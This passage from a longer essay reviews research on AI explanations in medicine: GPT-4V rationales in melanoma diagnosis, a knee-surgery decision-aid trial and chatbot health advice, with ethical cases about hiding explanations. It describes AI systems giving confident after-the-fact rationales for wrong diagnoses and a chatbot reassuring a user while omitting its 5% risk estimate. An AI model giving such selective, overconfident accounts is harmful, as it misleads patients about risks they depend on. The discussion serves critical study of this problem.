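*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 623 laypeople. It is a preprint, and Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. After a short tutorial, each participant looked at 12 pictures and decided whether each one showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI system gave its answer for each picture, and the researchers chose the pictures so that it was right about 10 of the 12.

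A separate group of 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing in the three diagnoses they thought most likely for pictures of rashes and other skin conditions. They used an AI that was right about 79% of the time.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of help. One group saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence level. The other three groups also saw either a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the prediction, similar pictures with the same diagnosis, or a short explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images. Everyone judged each picture twice, once with the AI's help and once without, and rated their confidence each time.

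Laypeople were right 69.7% of the time without help and 75.8% of the time with the AI. Nearly all of the gain came from harmless moles, and the laypeople's accuracy on melanomas hardly changed. The physicians named the correct condition first in only 11.5% of cases without help, and the AI raised this by about 21 percentage points.

| Kind of help | Laypeople, AI right | Laypeople, AI wrong | Laypeople, overall | Physicians, overall |
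|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

(The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.)

Written explanations helped laypeople most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The evidence that they hurt is weak on its own, because when the AI was wrong, the 6.5-point gap between the written explanation and the bare prediction wasn't statistically significant. But written explanations did significantly widen the gap between people's performance with correct and with incorrect advice, which suggests that they made people follow the AI more closely.

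The physicians' accuracy changed by about 2 points at most when the AI was wrong, but correct advice helped them a great deal. With the bare prediction, their accuracy changed by about 35 points more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. With the written explanation, that gap was about 22 points. The differences between the four kinds of help weren't significant for physicians.

Xu and colleagues concluded that the physicians' expertise protected them. It may have, but the physicians started at 11.5%, so they had little room to fall. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and followed the AI more than the physicians did. This comparison also has a weakness. The researchers called participants "deferential" if all their correct answers came when the AI was right. Each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, so the label also covers people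 who would have got those pictures wrong without the AI.

### Confidence in a wrong answer

In this experiment, GPT-4V only explained diagnoses made by the other system. The researchers gave it each diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reason for it, listing only criteria it was certain of and adding nothing else. So it wrote its reasons after the diagnosis had been made, like the hospital's language model that might have told Dave about his kidneys, and it had no instruction to mention signs that pointed to a different diagnosis.

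In one case, the AI misdiagnosed an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. It explained that the two halves of the mole didn't match. A reader could see in the picture that this was true and feel that she had checked the diagnosis, even though the halves of some harmless moles don't match either.

Readers can also overestimate how strongly a convincing explanation suggests that the answer is right. Suppose, to use invented figures, that GPT-4V can write a convincing explanation for 90 out of 100 correct predictions and 80 out of 100 wrong ones. The AI is right five times as often as it is wrong, so a convincing explanation should raise a reader's confidence only from 83% to 85%. A reader who assumes that GPT-4V can write one for only 30 out of 100 wrong predictions will be 94% confident.

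When the AI was wrong, the written explanations weakened the link between laypeople's confidence and their accuracy. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they were also more confident in their wrong answers. For physicians, the written explanations strengthened the link. Xu, the lead author, explained in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, but a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence.

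The instructions to GPT-4V may have exaggerated the effect, since they encouraged a confident tone. An explanation that also listed the signs against the diagnosis might mislead fewer people.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* also supports the view that specialists can use explanations. The 76 dermatologists in the study averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. But 20 of them did worse with the explanations, so even specialists can't count on explanations to help.

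### Patients choosing for themselves

*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of AI predictions in 201 patients with advanced arthritis who were considering a knee replacement. All received educational material about the condition and its treatments. Half also answered questions about how much lasting pain relief they wanted, whether they were ready to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. Before seeing the surgeon, these patients read a report that combined their answers with an AI system's predictions of how likely they were to benefit from the operation or suffer complications.

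The patients with the report scored 84.4 on a measure of decision quality, compared with 71.4 for the others. More of them got the treatment they preferred (91% versus 76%), and six to nine months later they regretted their decisions less. The two groups had similar rates of surgery, so the report doesn't seem to have worked by leading everyone to the same choice.

After six to nine months, the patients with the report rated their knees at 69.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 47 for the others, although the groups had been similar at three months. That difference seems too large for a report to have caused. Patients knew which group they were in, which may have affected both these ratings and their answers to the other questions.

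The trial also can't show which part of the report helped. It may have been the predictions, or the fact that somebody asked patients what they wanted. The AI system had learned from more than 700,000 people who had the operation, so it could predict how a patient would do after surgery but not how she would do without it.

Still, the trial measured something that the skin-lesion experiment couldn't. The question of whether a mole is a melanoma has a correct answer, so researchers can count how often an explanation leads volunteers to the wrong one. They couldn't mark Alice's choice right or wrong, because it depends on what she values. An explanation that leads her to reject the AI's recommendation may have served its purpose.

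The volunteers also had nothing at stake, because they were judging photographs of strangers' skin. Half of the moles were melanomas, a far higher proportion than most people will find on themselves. A patient may also remember that her mole was smaller last summer, which no volunteer could know.

The experiment applies to the factual part of a treatment choice. Alice can decide for herself whether six more months are worth the nausea. But if an AI tells her in fluent prose that chemotherapy will give her six months, she is probably no better at spotting a mistake than the volunteers were.

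### Hiding explanations because they mislead

Suppose Nora photographs a mole with an app, and the app labels the mole harmless. The developer has switched off the app's explanations because tests showed that they mislead people like her. Is the developer treating her paternalistically?

If he switched off text like GPT-4V's, he hid very little. A language model wrote it to fit the verdict, so Nora couldn't have learned from it what led to the verdict or how far to trust it. He is withholding misleading material, as a pharmacist might refuse to hand out a leaflet that makes a doubtful remedy sound proven. He acts for Nora's good without her agreement, but he doesn't bypass her judgement, because the text wouldn't have helped her to judge.

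Now suppose he knows that the app called the mole harmless largely because of a pen mark a nurse had drawn beside it. This explanation is faithful, and it is relevant because Nora could wash off the mark and take another picture, or see a doctor. If he hides it because he thinks she would lose faith in an app that is usually right, he is acting paternalistically, for much the same reason McLellan did. If he hides it to protect sales, he is being self-serving.

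A faithful explanation can also be irrelevant. A heat map might show only that the app based its result on the mole rather than the skin around it, which Nora would have assumed anyway. Her doctor can leave it out, just as he can leave out the physics of the scanner, as long as he shows it to her if she asks.

The hardest case is a faithful and relevant explanation that users misread. Perhaps the app relied on the mole's even colour, which is a real but weak sign that a mole is harmless, and users in tests take it as proof. If the developer hides this, he avoids misleading them, but he is also being paternalistic, because he withholds a true fact about the advice when he expects them to reason badly with it. He should first try adding context, such as "Harmless moles often have an even colour, but so do some melanomas." If he has tried several versions and users still do worse with the explanation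 than without it, he has a fair case for leaving it out by default, provided that he tells them it exists and lets them see it.

The developer shouldn't hide every unfaithful explanation, though. The reason the secondary system gave Alice included a prediction of how much chemotherapy would extend her life, and she needs that prediction if it is sound. He should check such claims rather than discard them.

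The developer also needs to be right that the explanations do more harm than good. In the skin-lesion experiment, they probably didn't. Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, and the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, the explanations would lower overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. But this calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. If the explanations made people dismiss more melanomas, a developer could have good reason to remove the explanations even though they raised overall accuracy.

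Removing the explanations would leave most of the problem. Laypeople who saw only a wrong prediction lost 14.6 points, compared with 21.1 for those who also read an explanation. If the developer hides the explanation to protect Nora but still shows her the verdict, he should at least tell her how often such verdicts are wrong.

### Requests, uncertainty and goals

The developer could put the explanation behind a button and let Nora decide how much to read, like the patient whose psychiatrist offers to explain what lithium does in the brain. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a similar approach for surgical patients, in which a language model presents approved information in layers or in conversation, and a clinician reviews its output.

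However, a misleading explanation is just as misleading when someone presses a button to see it. The skin-lesion experiment showed participants an explanation whether or not they wanted one, so it doesn't show who would ask for one. Its results suggest that the people who most need help may be the worst at judging the help they get. Laypeople who were never right when the AI was wrong had an initial accuracy of 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others.

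Another option is to state the AI's uncertainty. The participants who saw a prediction without an explanation also saw how confident the AI was, and wrong predictions still misled many of them. So a confidence figure isn't enough by itself, although we can't tell whether it helped, because the experiment had no group that saw a prediction without one.

Such a figure helps only if it is lower when the AI is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI gets 100 of 120 pictures right. If the app shows "83% accurate" under every picture, Nora can't tell which verdicts to doubt. Suppose instead that it labels 80 pictures "clear" and gets 76 of them right, and labels the other 40 "unclear" and gets 24 right. Then 16 of its 20 mistakes come with a warning. Xu wants health AI to go further and sometimes tell users, "You should not rely heavily on this answer." That would be more useful to Nora than a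 list of reasons, if the developer can show that the warning appears in the right cases.

Zewe reports a third suggestion, to make users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. The evidence for this is weaker than the publicity suggests. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer first, but this difference was not statistically significant in the preprint. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Asking Nora what she has noticed about her mole would still be sensible, because she may know that it has been bleeding.

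For a treatment choice, the best evidence supports giving patients predictions tied to their goals. In the knee trial, Jayakumar and colleagues asked patients what they wanted and told them their chances of getting it, which is close to what Alice needed from Bob.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people now get medical advice from AI without a doctor's involvement. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which one in three people used AI for advice about their physical or mental health.

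A chatbot that can identify medical conditions accurately may still be of little use to patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people to work out what might be wrong in invented medical scenarios and what to do about it. On their own, the language models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so only about a third of the time, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. This was partly because users left out details the models needed. Companies have since released much better models, which may ask better questions, but these still can't take into account symptoms that users don't mention.

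This matters most for facts that a patient doesn't know are relevant. A man who takes lithium might ask a chatbot what to take for a headache without mentioning the lithium. The chatbot could suggest ibuprofen and give several good reasons, and he wouldn't know that the most important fact was missing. A pharmacist would probably have asked what else he was taking, and the company can train its chatbot to ask too.

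No doctor is withholding anything from the chatbot's user, but the company that runs it can still act paternalistically. If the company instructs the chatbot never to mention cancer because the word frightens people, it is following the same policy as the Chicago doctors of 1961, with far more patients. Making the chatbot refuse to interpret photographs of moles because it does so badly in tests is different, since the company is refusing to give unreliable advice. The company should then have the chatbot explain that it can't do this reliably, because a user may take a vague answer as reassurance.

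Suppose Nora is deciding whether to see a doctor about a mole, and she asks a chatbot. She thinks missing a melanoma would be 100 times as bad as making a needless appointment, so she should go if the chance of melanoma is more than about 1%. If the chatbot puts the chance at 5%, it could truthfully tell her that the mole is probably harmless and give three accurate reasons. But it may never show her the 5% estimate, which is the reason she should see a doctor.

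Xu thinks a good system would help a patient arrive at her appointment ready to say what she has noticed, what remains uncertain and what she wants to ask. That would work well for Nora if she can get an appointment soon. If she can't get one for two months, she also needs to know which changes in the mole would mean she shouldn't wait.
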